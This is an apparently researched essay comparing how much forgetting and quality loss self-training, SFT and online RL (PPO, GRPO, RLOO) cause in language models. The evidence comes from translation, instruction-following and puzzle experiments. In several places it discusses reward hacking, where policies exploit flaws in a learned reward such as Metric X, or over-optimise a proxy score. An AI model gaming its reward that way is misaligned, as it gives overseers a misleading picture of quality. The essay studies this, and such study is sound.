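The claim that self-training has the lower alignment tax goes back to one translation experiment. Gulcehre and colleagues trained a small German-to-English model on IWSLT 2014, a public dataset of about 160,000 sentence pairs. The reward came from Metric X, a model trained on human ratings of translations. It scores each translation against the German sentence, without using a human reference translation.

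### ReST against PPO

The table gives each model's average reward, out of 100, on sentences held out from training.

| Model | Average reward | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model (start) | 70.9 | none |
| PPO | 71.6 | 0.7 |
| ReST, one Grow step, no Improve steps | 71.9 | 1.0 |
| ReST, one Grow step, four Improve steps | 77.8 | 6.9 |
| ReST, two Grow steps, three Improve steps | 83.1 | 12.2 |

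On the same sentences, BLEU fell by nearly 8 points for PPO and did not change for ReST. BLEU measures how many short sequences of words a translation shares with a human reference. Write p₁ for the share of the translation's single words that appear in the reference, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ for the same share of its two-, three- and four-word sequences. Then

BLEU = 100 · B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4),

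where B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is a penalty below 1.

Suppose the reference is "The train is delayed" and the model writes "The train is late". Three of the four words match, as do two of the three pairs and one of the two triples, but the four-word sequence does not. Scored on its own, this good translation would get 0 because p₄ is 0. BLEU normally pools the counts over a whole test set, which avoids such extremes, but it still penalises a correct translation for using different words.

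Gulcehre and colleagues see PPO's fall in BLEU as a sign of possible reward hacking, where the policy exploits flaws in Metric X. They infer that ReST has a lower alignment tax than online RL. The unequal rewards don't weaken this inference, because ReST did better on both measures. If the BLEU result holds for the two ReST models that used Improve steps (the paper doesn't say which models the result covers), those models gained roughly 10 and 17 times as much reward as PPO, with no tax. The inference is weakest in assuming that this PPO run is a good example of online RL.

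### Was PPO a fair test of online RL?

PPO's reward gain is surprisingly small. A policy that exploits its reward model should earn a much higher score from it, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where the proxy score kept climbing while quality fell. Here PPO gained less than ReST with no Improve steps, which fine-tunes the model on all 100 candidates per sentence and makes no use of the reward. This suggests that PPO learned very little from Metric X.

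The PPO setup came from Donato, Yu and colleagues' *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation* (2022). They trained models on nine translation tasks with BLEU as the reward, and found that PPO runs typically improved for a while and then got dramatically worse. They reported the checkpoint with the highest BLEU on development data, so their results don't include the decline. On the same German-to-English dataset, PPO raised BLEU from 30.1 to 31.0.

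Gulcehre and colleagues don't say how they chose their PPO checkpoint. A late checkpoint could have lost 8 BLEU points through instability, without exploiting Metric X. Neither explanation fits perfectly, since exploitation should have raised the reward more and a full collapse should have lowered it. A run that improved at first and then partly collapsed would fit both the reward and the BLEU result. A plot of reward and BLEU during training could show which explanation is right, but the paper reports the BLEU result in a single sentence, with no scores for individual models and no repeated runs.

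Donato and colleagues attributed the instability largely to PPO's reward normalisation, which compared each translation with the average for the whole batch. Translations of difficult sentences mostly fell below that average, so training discouraged even the best translations of those sentences. MAD, their own online RL method, compares translations of the same sentence with one another, using the same formula as GRPO's advantage, and did not show the sudden collapse. This fix may not work for PPO, because preliminary runs that added it to PPO gave mixed results.

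One of their MAD experiments nearly repeats the disputed comparison. It used the same dataset, and the reward was BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a human reference. BLEU fell from 30.1 to 29.5, a tax of 0.6 points instead of nearly 8. They chose this checkpoint for its BLEURT score, so the selection did not favour BLEU. When they rewarded an equal mixture of six metrics, including BLEU and BLEURT, BLEU rose to 32.2. BLEURT is probably harder to exploit than Metric X because it uses a reference, which could explain some of the difference. Still, the result shows that online RL on a learned reward can have a small tax on this dataset.

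### Did both methods have an anchor?

ReST also trained on human translations, which PPO probably did not. BLEU rewards similarity to human translations, so training on them could protect the score directly. There was only about one for every 100 candidates from the model. But with one Grow step, every other training example came from the starting model, which also limited how far ReST could move from it.

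Donato and colleagues' version of PPO has no KL penalty or human translations in its objective. Even with clipping, many small steps can take the model far from where it started. Gulcehre and colleagues mention no extra safeguard, so their experiment appears to compare self-training with an anchor to online RL without one. An anchor can make a large difference to PPO. For InstructGPT, mixing in pretraining text recovered about three-quarters of the drop in French-to-English translation performance.

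A recent experiment gives a better idea of what online RL can do with a small translation model. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used GRPO to train the 600-million- and 1.3-billion-parameter versions of the multilingual translation model NLLB-200. The reward averaged two learned scores that, like Metric X, don't use a reference translation. They trained each version separately to translate from English into 13 languages.

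BLEU rose in 23 of the 26 cases, and the largest fall was 0.34 points. The largest rise was 9.2 points, for Traditional Chinese, but the starting model had an unusually obvious fault to correct there because it often confused the Traditional and Simplified scripts. In a small blind test, annotators preferred the GRPO translations into Traditional Chinese on 68% of sentences and the starting model's on 8%. They had no clear preference in Bengali, Turkish or Polish, where the automatic gains were smaller.

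These models had safeguards too, since training changed only a small set of added weights and the objective included a weak KL penalty. Removing the penalty made little difference in the two languages tested, perhaps because the limit on trainable weights was enough. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested the trained models on French, Hindi and Russian, which were not part of the training. Scores on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, rose by 0.34 points on average, and the largest fall was 0.16.

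However, in a longer experiment, the smaller model's score collapsed for one language, Tibetan. It started at 23 chrF++, gained about 2.5 points by the best checkpoint, and fell below 2 by the end of training. All 12 candidates for a sentence had begun to receive nearly the same reward, and because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, trivial differences produced large updates. The same run could end in a gain or an almost total loss depending on when training stopped, which is a good reason not to treat one PPO result as the tax of online RL.

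### What a change in BLEU means

The size of PPO's tax also depends on how much a lower BLEU score matters. In *TAT-R1*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to translate between Chinese and English. One run used COMET, a learned metric that judges meaning, as the quality reward, and another added BLEU to it. They scored the results with BLEU and two other learned metrics, COMETKiwi and XCOMET, and also tested translation into German, which was not in the training data.

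| Test | Start | COMET reward | COMET and BLEU reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Chinese: BLEU | 37.36 | 36.12 | 40.98 |
| English to Chinese: COMETKiwi | 71.65 | 75.79 | 71.33 |
| English to Chinese: XCOMET | 75.46 | 79.42 | 77.08 |
| English to German: BLEU | 25.87 | 24.52 | 27.37 |
| English to German: COMETKiwi | 67.05 | 70.26 | 66.49 |
| English to German: XCOMET | 88.65 | 90.17 | 88.77 |

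With COMET alone as the reward, BLEU fell by 1.2 points for translation into Chinese and 1.4 into German, while both learned metrics rose. From Chinese to English, BLEU hardly changed. Adding BLEU to the reward raised BLEU but lowered the learned scores compared with using COMET alone. Li and colleagues also read examples and found these translations noticeably less fluent.

A small fall in BLEU can therefore mean that a model is choosing different words rather than translating worse. This evidence is limited because COMETKiwi and XCOMET are closely related to the metric that supplied the reward and may share its errors. The share of technical terms translated correctly into German, a more independent check, rose slightly from 53.3% to 54.4%.

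A large difference in BLEU is harder to dismiss. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* compares two ways of training Qwen3-4B on Tibetan. One model had SFT on all the available examples. The other had SFT on 5,000 examples, then GRPO with a reward based mainly on a learned model's measure of similarity in meaning to a reference. In Tibetan-to-Chinese translation, the SFT-only model scored 60.1 BLEU and the GRPO model 45.2. GPT-5.2, which judged the translations without seeing a reference, also preferred the SFT-only model's translation in 59.2% of cases and the GRPO model's in 33.5%.

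In headline writing, the SFT model scored higher than the GRPO model on ROUGE-L, another measure of overlap with a reference, by 31.0 to 25.3. But the judge preferred the GRPO headline in 51.2% of cases and the SFT headline in 35.1%. An article can have many good headlines, so overlap with a single example is a weak measure of quality. Good translations of the same text vary less. PPO's loss of nearly 8 points lies between the small falls in *TAT-R1* and the 15-point gap in Tibetan translation. It would be about a quarter of the score of Donato and colleagues' starting model, so it probably reflects some drop in quality as well as different wording.

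The Tibetan experiment also used a Chinese reading test to measure the tax on an existing ability. After translation training, the GRPO model scored 47.0 and the SFT model 41.8. After headline training, the gap was 0.9 points. The study attributes the first gap to the choice of method, but the GRPO model had also learned less, as its translations had an average similarity of 0.72 to the references, compared with 0.83 for SFT. The SFT run also used 40 times the learning rate and made three passes over the data instead of one. The experiment doesn't test self-training, because the SFT model learned from human examples rather than its own filtered outputs. The same is true of an SFT run in *TAT-R1*, which left the model translating into Chinese when the prompt asked for German.

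### What ReST's steady BLEU score missed

BLEU can stay steady when translation quality has dropped, just as it can fall by more than quality does. Gulcehre and colleagues asked human raters to score translations from ReST models and the supervised model from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST beat the supervised model, but the raters ranked the versions differently from Metric X, and their scores favoured stopping after one Grow step. The second Grow step had added 5.3 points of reward on the German-to-English task, so some of that gain was probably reward overoptimisation.

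Metric X had known weaknesses that could explain this. It sometimes gave a translation a higher score when the sentence appeared twice, whatever its original quality. Its scores also varied widely for translations that people rated poorly, perhaps because it was trained mostly on good ones. Gulcehre and colleagues found that Metric X became less reliable as the policy moved away from the starting model, and suggested retraining it on new human ratings between Grow steps.

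These ratings make ReST's advantage less certain. They support the claim that ReST improved translation but also show that self-training can overfit to a reward model. The paper reports no human ratings for PPO, so BLEU is the only evidence that PPO did more damage.

### Self-training can cause forgetting too

BLEU in this experiment measures German-to-English translation, the task the model was learning. A fall in BLEU could reveal exploitation of the reward model, but a steady score doesn't show whether training causes a model to forget other abilities, and this model had no others to test. Lin and colleagues measured the alignment tax on several of a chat model's other abilities.

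They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, to create the starting model. They then trained it with rejection sampling, a form of self-training almost identical to RAFT. Each round sampled from the updated model, which they found much more efficient than always sampling from the original.

Reading comprehension and French-to-English translation kept declining as the reward rose, so self-training with a learned reward had a clear and growing alignment tax. This doesn't contradict the ReST result, because a method could avoid exploiting its reward model and still cause forgetting. But it does mean that ReST's steady BLEU score isn't evidence that self-training has no tax in general.

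Lin and colleagues also trained models with DPO and with PPO plus a KL penalty. They remark that DPO had a lower tax than other algorithms, in line with earlier research. But they make this remark without giving the reward each method gained, and a method that changes the model less will often have a lower tax for that reason alone. DPO also learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers, so it is neither online RL nor self-training. The main text mainly compares remedies, such as averaging the weights of the models from before and after training, and doesn't rank rejection sampling against PPO.

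### RAFT, PPO and simpler online methods

*RAFT* (2023), the paper that introduced reward-ranked fine-tuning, compares its method with PPO across a range of rewards. It measures the tax as a loss of fluency, using perplexity, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability that a model gives each token of a text. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens.

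As the reward rose, PPO's perplexity quickly got worse, while RAFT's stayed fairly stable. RAFT reached the highest average reward of the models tested, 2.294, with a perplexity of 4.031. It balanced reward and perplexity better than PPO once the reward passed 1.85, so its advantage appears mainly at high rewards. This evidence is stronger than ReST's single BLEU result because it shows how both measures changed during training. It still covers only one kind of loss, because a model can keep writing fluent English after losing other abilities, such as translating French.

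*Back to Basics* (2024), a later comparison, suggests that the problem may lie with PPO rather than with online RL. It tested several methods on Llama-based models, using Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers. One was REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), an online RL method that needs no value model. RLOO samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average of the others.

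RLOO, RAFT and REINFORCE with a baseline all had similar perplexity, much lower than PPO's. If perplexity depended mainly on whether a method was online RL or self-training, RLOO should have been closer to PPO than to RAFT. PPO's answers were also unusually short, averaging 16 tokens, which may be another sign that it had trained poorly. REINFORCE without a baseline also had high perplexity, so using a simple algorithm isn't enough to avoid the tax. Both online methods that did well subtract a baseline to reduce noise in the updates, but PPO's value model is meant to do the same, so the baseline can't be the whole explanation.

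RLOO also achieved more reward than RAFT, with similar fluency and diversity. At higher KL, RAFT gained less reward than RLOO and moved further from the reference policy. On these measures, the alignment tax of RLOO, the better online method, was no higher than that of self-training with RAFT.

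## Which pays less when answers can be checked?

When a program can check the answers, online RL has mostly had a lower alignment tax than self-training that samples only once. The ReST result seems to point the other way, since self-training did better there with a learned reward. How often a method samples may matter more than whether it is online RL or self-training, because self-training that draws new samples before each pass over the data also forgets little. However, one 2026 study found substantial forgetting with online RL, and another found that the learning rate mattered far more than the source of the samples.

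A verifiable reward also makes the alignment tax easier to interpret. The policy has no reward model to exploit, so a lower score on another metric is probably due to forgetting or a change in how the policy responds, rather than reward overoptimisation.

### Four kinds of training on the same task

Chen and colleagues started from four instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 with 1 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 with 1.5 and 7 billion. They trained each model on one of three tasks. In IFEval, the model must follow checkable instructions, such as a word limit. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In Countdown, the model must write an equation that combines a list of numbers to reach a given target.

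They compared four kinds of training:

- **SFT** on correct answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model.
- **One-round self-training**, in which the starting model writes five answers to each prompt and then learns from all the correct ones.
- **Resampled self-training**, which generates new answers at the start of each pass over the prompts.
- **Online RL** with GRPO, which samples five answers per prompt and makes one update before sampling again.

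This table shows the results for SFT, GRPO and REINFORCE on the two larger models, in percentage points. REINFORCE here used the raw reward instead of an advantage. The tax is the average loss over a mathematics test, two safety tests and the two other tasks.

| Model and target task | SFT gain | SFT tax | REINFORCE gain | REINFORCE tax | GRPO gain | GRPO tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
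| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 8.6 | −0.1 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 7.5 | −0.8 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 6.4 | −0.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 11.9 | −0.1 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

SFT raised Llama's MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its other scores by an average of 38.5 points. GRPO raised its MMLU score by 14.6 points without lowering the others.

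SFT and GRPO did not reach equal performance in every comparison. On IFEval, SFT gained about 7 points more than GRPO with both models, which may explain some of its extra tax. In the other four rows, GRPO gained about as much as SFT or more, with a tax close to zero. Their gains were closest with Qwen on MMLU, where SFT gained 9.4 points with a tax of 14.6 and GRPO gained 8.4 with a tax of 0.2. SFT's one extra point of gain is unlikely to explain such a large difference in tax.

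Tuning effort is harder to judge. For each model, every method used the same learning rate, which was 0.0001 for the two small models and 0.000005 for the two larger ones. A shared rate isn't necessarily fair, because SFT may work best at a different rate from GRPO. Chen and colleagues tried a lower rate for one-round self-training, which reduced both forgetting and learning, but they report no similar search for SFT on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. That model's rate was already one-twentieth of the rate for the small models, so an obviously excessive learning rate probably doesn't explain the 38.5-point loss.

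Some of the loss may be a change in behaviour rather than forgetting. Chen and colleagues also tested the larger models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a model's replies to ordinary requests beat GPT-4's. Llama's win rate was 41.6% before training on Countdown, 42.0% after training with GRPO and 0.0% after SFT. The SFT model had probably stopped giving normal replies, perhaps because it treated every request as a number puzzle. Few-shot prompts or brief retraining could show how much ability remains. Either way, the model would need repair before it could be used as a chat assistant.

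### Sampling once or before every pass

SFT on a larger model's answers isn't self-training, so its high tax doesn't show how self-training compares with online RL. The results for the two small models help because they include the tax of one round of self-training.

| Model and target task | SFT tax | One-round self-training tax | GRPO tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.2 | 6.9 | 1.6 |
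| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 28.9 | 34.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 24.2 | 25.3 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 6.2 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 11.9 | 14.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 29.5 | 19.5 | 0.9 |

Training a model on its own answers did not protect it from forgetting. In three of the six cases, one-round self-training had a higher tax than SFT on the 70-billion-parameter model's answers. GRPO's tax never exceeded 1.6 points.

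Resampling made a large difference to forgetting. Chen and colleagues tested it with the two Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, adding passes until accuracy on the target task matched SFT's, so the methods are compared at nearly equal performance. Resampled self-training reached that level with little or no forgetting. It needed more than the two passes used in the other fine-tuning runs, but longer training usually increases forgetting, so the extra passes probably didn't help it on the held-out tasks.

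Unlike the GRPO results, this result doesn't cover Llama or Countdown. These gaps matter because one-round self-training had its highest taxes with Llama, and Countdown was its worst task with Qwen. Resampling may work less well when the starting model has more to learn or forgets more easily.

Fine-tuning on data from an online RL run can also have a low tax. Chen and colleagues saved the answers that GRPO generated during training and used them for SFT. The resulting models gained slightly less than the GRPO-trained models and forgot slightly more. The samples therefore don't have to come from the exact model that learns from them. This saves little computation for a developer who has to run GRPO first, but it could help one who wants to reuse data from a finished run.

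### Comparing the best runs

Shenfeld and colleagues compared Pareto frontiers to account for unequal performance. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then measured its losses on six benchmarks covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. For the mathematics SFT data, they gave DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, up to 16 attempts at each problem and kept one correct solution per problem. These solutions covered 96% of the dataset. GPT-4o supplied the chemistry answers. The online RL runs used GRPO.

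As accuracy on the new task rose, performance on the six benchmarks stayed nearly constant with GRPO but fell with SFT. The contrast was greatest in mathematics, where even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp loss on the benchmarks. In chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old abilities at lower new-task accuracy, then lost them quickly as accuracy approached its highest levels. A developer who needs only a modest improvement in chemistry would therefore see a smaller difference between the methods than one who wants the best possible score.

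Online RL also preserved old skills better than SFT outside language tasks. Shenfeld and colleagues showed this by training a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters to pick up a can in simulation, then testing it on opening and closing drawers. Using a larger model didn't stop SFT from eroding old skills. In chemistry, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all lost a substantial part of their general performance in reaching high accuracy with SFT.

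Shenfeld and colleagues tried 80 combinations of settings for SFT and only 10 for GRPO. The SFT grid had five learning rates, two learning-rate schedules, one or two passes over the data, and four batch sizes. The GRPO grid had five learning rates and one or two updates per batch. This imbalance favoured SFT, but GRPO still did better. The exact size of the gap is less certain than its direction, because they drew each frontier by discarding runs more than 2 accuracy points below it and fitting a smooth curve to the rest.

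They also checked whether the losses were more than a change in answer format. They fed random Wikipedia paragraphs to models with similar accuracy on the new task and compared their internal representations with those of the starting model. On a measure where 1 means the representations have the same structure, the GRPO model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56. So SFT had changed how the model represents unrelated text, but this doesn't show how many of the lost abilities could not be recovered.

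These frontiers are strong evidence that online RL has a lower alignment tax than SFT on other models' answers. They don't show whether it also has a lower tax than self-training, because none of the SFT data came from the model being trained.

### Fresh samples or lessons from wrong answers?

GRPO differs from SFT both in where its data comes from and in learning from wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025), Lai and colleagues also reported that online RL forgets less than SFT. They attributed this to how the algorithm estimates the advantage, which they argued holds back harmful updates. If they are right, self-training would have a higher alignment tax than GRPO even with fresh samples, because it discards wrong answers and doesn't estimate an advantage.

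Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry task with four methods that separate the two differences.

| Source of answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy, sampled during training | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Other models, fixed before training | SFT | SimPO |

SimPO is a method that learns from pairs of answers. In this version, training maximises

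log σ( log π(good | x) − log π(bad | x) − 1 ),

which pushes the probability of a correct answer above that of a wrong one. The correct answers were the same ones that SFT used, and the wrong ones came from another model.

1–0 REINFORCE had about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT, so learning from wrong answers wasn't what kept the tax low. Since 1–0 REINFORCE amounts to self-training with new samples before every update, this suggests that self-training would have the same low tax if it sampled often enough.

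The REINFORCE results from Chen and colleagues support the same conclusion. REINFORCE had little or no tax in most cases, although it lost 7.7 points with Llama on IFEval, more than twice as much as GRPO. Its low tax is less impressive where it learned little, as on Countdown with Llama, where it gained 7.5 points and GRPO gained 60.4. But with Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained 11.9 points, slightly more than SFT's 10.4, and had no tax, while SFT lost 29.2 points. The advantage estimate seems to help a model learn the new task more than it helps the model keep its old abilities.

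Chen and colleagues also removed the KL penalty from GRPO, and the balance between gain and tax stayed about the same, except with Llama models on IFEval. The runs by Shenfeld and colleagues had no penalty either. Together, these results make the penalty an unlikely explanation for most of the difference between online RL and SFT.

The four-way test was fair in performance and tuning, since it compared trade-off curves and gave SimPO the same grid of settings as SFT. But it covered only one task and one model size, and both who wrote the answers and when they were written changed between its rows. One-round self-training separates these factors because the model writes its own answers before training. That method had a high tax in most of Chen and colleagues' small-model runs, which suggests that timing matters as well as authorship.

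Neither test fully refutes Lai and colleagues' claim. They trained vision-language models on one task after another, whereas both tests used language models and a single new task. The advantage estimate could still help in the setting Lai and colleagues studied.

### Forgetting over a series of tasks

In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models on a harder series of tasks to test whether online RL is immune to forgetting, as the near-zero taxes above might suggest. They argue that earlier benchmarks made forgetting look too mild. Lai and colleagues, for example, tested a Qwen2.5 model on datasets released two to seven years before it. The model may have seen similar material in pretraining, which could make those abilities easier to keep.

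Luo and colleagues chose five datasets from 2025 on which Qwen3-VL models had plenty of room to improve. They trained each model on the tasks in this order: medical images, finding the shortest path through a map, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. The table compares SFT with GRPO and with GSPO, a related online RL algorithm that computes its probability ratio for a whole output instead of each token. "When learned" is the accuracy on each task straight after training on it, averaged over the five tasks, and "at the end" is the average after training on all five. The last column is the tax relative to the starting model on 11 other benchmarks.

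| Model | Method | When learned | At the end | Tax on other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | SFT | 57.5% | 35.3% | 15.1 |
| 2B | GRPO | 55.9% | 44.3% | 6.2 |
| 2B | GSPO | 64.7% | 49.9% | 4.0 |
| 4B | SFT | 62.8% | 40.3% | 14.6 |
| 4B | GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 6.4 |
| 4B | GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 8.6 |
| 8B | SFT | 62.6% | 42.6% | 8.8 |
| 8B | GRPO | 66.1% | 56.6% | 4.7 |
| 8B | GSPO | 69.4% | 55.6% | 6.0 |

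Models trained with online RL clearly forget earlier tasks in this setting. The smallest model found the shortest path in 54.8% of cases just after GRPO training on that task, but in only 27.8% after training on the geometry task and 17.1% by the end of the sequence. The 4-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO finished at 15.3% on the same task, below the 20.8% it scored before any training.

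Scores on other benchmarks also rose in some cases and fell in others. GRPO raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematics with pictures, from 56.9% to 65.1%. That gain isn't surprising, because three of the five training tasks involved geometry, puzzles or charts. But the model's score on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday scenes, fell from 68.2% to 47.6%.

Longer training probably explains part of the contrast with the earlier experiments. The two smaller models were trained for 2,700 updates, compared with roughly 200 to 300 for two passes over the data in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The new tasks were also further from what the models could already do. A low alignment tax after a short run on one familiar task may therefore not last if a developer keeps training the model on new tasks.

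A KL penalty did not reliably help. With GRPO, it lowered the accuracy models reached when they first learned the tasks. Final accuracy was higher with the penalty for the 4-billion-parameter model but lower for the 2-billion-parameter one. Luo and colleagues had more success with their own method, which limits changes to the weights that changed most during earlier tasks.

SFT still had the highest tax at every model size. GSPO learned more than SFT and lost less in all three cases, so comparing them doesn't require matched performance. But each method had only one set of hyperparameters, and SFT was handicapped by training on bare answers, while the online RL models could write out their reasoning first. Learning to answer immediately may have stopped the SFT models from reasoning on other benchmarks, which would lower their scores without erasing the underlying ability. The experiment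 shows that online RL can have a substantial tax, but it included no self-training, so it doesn't show whether resampled self-training would have a lower one.

### When the learning rate matters more

Most comparisons of online RL with SFT change the loss, and often the learning rate, as well as the source of the samples. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar, 2026) tried to isolate the effect of the source by using distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger "teacher". Either model can write the text on which these probabilities are compared, while everything else stays the same.

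The main student was Llama 3.2 1B. Its teachers were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each trained on either medical questions, science questions or Countdown with three numbers. Piskorz and colleagues ran 150 updates at each of two learning rates, with three seeds per setting. They also varied whether the student matched the teacher using forward KL, which weights each possible next token by the teacher's probability, or reverse KL, which weights it by the student's.

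With forward KL, average accuracy on the new tasks was 71% to 73% whichever model wrote the text and at either learning rate, which makes the methods' forgetting easy to compare. The average score on seven other benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 0.00001, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at 0.00005. These ranges cover both sources of text and both kinds of KL, so fresh samples from the student gave no consistent protection against forgetting.

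A finer series of learning rates on Countdown gave the same result. Forgetting increased with the learning rate, and at equal rates the student usually forgot slightly less when trained on the teacher's text than on its own. Piskorz and colleagues also generated text by blending the two models' probabilities, and forgetting changed very little as they shifted the blend from the teacher to the student. They found the same pattern with a pair of Qwen models and when they removed the usual limit on the size of each gradient.

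This is the best controlled of these studies, with the same settings for each source of text and nearly equal performance under forward KL. It weakens any claim that sampling from the current model is enough to prevent forgetting, and it casts doubt on comparisons that give SFT only one learning rate. This second objection applies less to Shenfeld and colleagues' frontiers, because their SFT runs included the learning rate of 0.00001, at which the distilled students forgot almost nothing.

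But in distillation, unlike in online RL and self-training, a teacher provides the target for every token, even when the student generated the preceding text. With a verifiable reward, training can reinforce only correct answers that appear in the samples, so it matters which model generates them. Fresh samples from the student can therefore have little effect in distillation and still matter in online RL. Having a target for every token may also be why the low learning rate was enough for distillation here, whereas one-round self-training learned too little at a low rate in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

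Training on fresh samples had benefits that the forgetting scores didn't measure. On a harder version of Countdown with four numbers, students that had learned from their own text were 10% to 15% more accurate than those that had learned from the teacher's. This advantage didn't reliably last through further training with online RL, and some students that started near zero on the harder puzzles finished among the best. In another test, Piskorz and colleagues told the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students mostly switched to Spanish too, except when they learned from their own text with reverse KL. A developer who wants a new skill without the teacher's habits might prefer that combination, even if ordinary benchmarks show no difference in alignment tax.

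### Can self-training earn the same reward?

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, compared how much GRPO and self-training improve target-task performance when both use the same prompts and answer checker. The comparison used Qwen3-4B-Base and multi-step number puzzles. One puzzle takes the whole numbers from 3 to 51, keeps the multiples of 8, squares them, reverses the digits of each result and asks for the lower of the two middle values, which is 652.

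Chaudhry used three sets of prompts: 100 easy puzzles, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed puzzles that the starting model solved on some attempts but not all. On the easy and mixed sets, each method had 19,200 sampled answers to learn from. Self-training drew all of them from the starting model, while GRPO drew 64 from the current policy for each of 300 updates. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test puzzles.

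| Training prompts | One-round self-training | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

One-round self-training hardly improved on the starting model. Poor tuning is unlikely to be the reason. Chaudhry tried nine combinations of learning rate and training length for self-training on each prompt set, 27 runs in all, but used a single existing recipe for GRPO. However, self-training made nearly 2,000 updates on the mixed prompts and nearly 7,000 on the easy ones, while GRPO made 300.

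Resampling recovered part of the difference. On the 73 selected prompts, three rounds of self-training reached 70.1%, 3.2 points above one round and 7.7 below GRPO. Chaudhry notes that extra training could account for some of the 3.2-point gain, and that testing the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points.

This version of self-training also had a fixable weakness. It kept every correct answer, so puzzles the starting model found easy dominated the data. In the mixed set, only 595 of the 7,961 answers it trained on came from hard puzzles. GRPO made most of its gains on hard test puzzles, where training on the mixed set raised the score from 29.0% to 58.0%. Limiting the number of correct answers kept per problem, as ReST-EM does, might have narrowed the gap with GRPO.

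The experiment doesn't show which method has the lower tax. On a set of longer and harder puzzles, between 20% and 55% of the GRPO models' answers reached the length limit and counted as wrong, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from those scores. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, rose from 88.0% to about 91% or 92% with self-training and about 93% with GRPO. But a model rewarded only for stating a final answer clearly, whether right or wrong, also reached 93.2%, so much of the improvement may have come from better formatting.

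If one-round self-training gains nothing on a task, its tax can't be compared with GRPO's at a gain of 10 points, because no self-training checkpoint reaches that gain. Self-training that samples more often might reach it. Xiong and colleagues found that RAFT, which draws new samples for every batch, came fairly close to GRPO in mathematics, but they had hundreds of thousands of training problems rather than 100.

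## Why would the training procedure affect the tax?

The leading explanation is that online RL reaches a given reward with a smaller change to the model. Many policies can solve the same task. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that online RL tends to find one close to the starting policy, as measured by KL divergence, while SFT moves toward its example answers, however far they are from that policy. This explanation fits SFT on another model's answers well, but it accounts less well for one-round self-training, which forgets a lot even though it learns from the starting model's own answers.

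### The closest policy that is always right

Suppose the starting policy gives a wrong answer 50% of the time, one right answer 30% of the time, and another right answer 20% of the time. Rejection sampling draws answers from this policy and throws away the wrong ones, so the two right answers make up 60% and 40% of what remains. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that no other distribution that is always right has a lower KL divergence from the starting policy.

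The proof is short. Write S for the set of right answers, π₀(S) for their total probability, and π₀|S for the starting policy restricted to S and rescaled to add up to one. Any distribution q that gives only right answers satisfies

KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ π₀|S) − log π₀(S).

The last term is the same for every q, and the first is zero only when q equals π₀|S, the distribution that rejection sampling produces. In the example, the minimum KL divergence from π₀ is −log 0.5, or 0.69 nats. A policy that always gives the last answer is also 100% correct, but its KL divergence from π₀ is −log 0.2, or 1.61 nats.

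SFT on another model's answers can add to the tax in this way, because the policy also learns to favour the right answers that the other model gives most often. Online RL trains the policy on its own answers, so it has no outside pattern to copy. With rewards of 0 and 1, each policy-gradient step moves the policy towards its own right answers, in their current proportions.

### The convergence theorem

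Repeating this step gives a procedure with two alternating parts: filter the current policy's answers, then refit the policy to what is left. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that the procedure converges to the policy with the lowest KL(π ‖ π₀) among the always-correct policies that the model can represent. They assume that:

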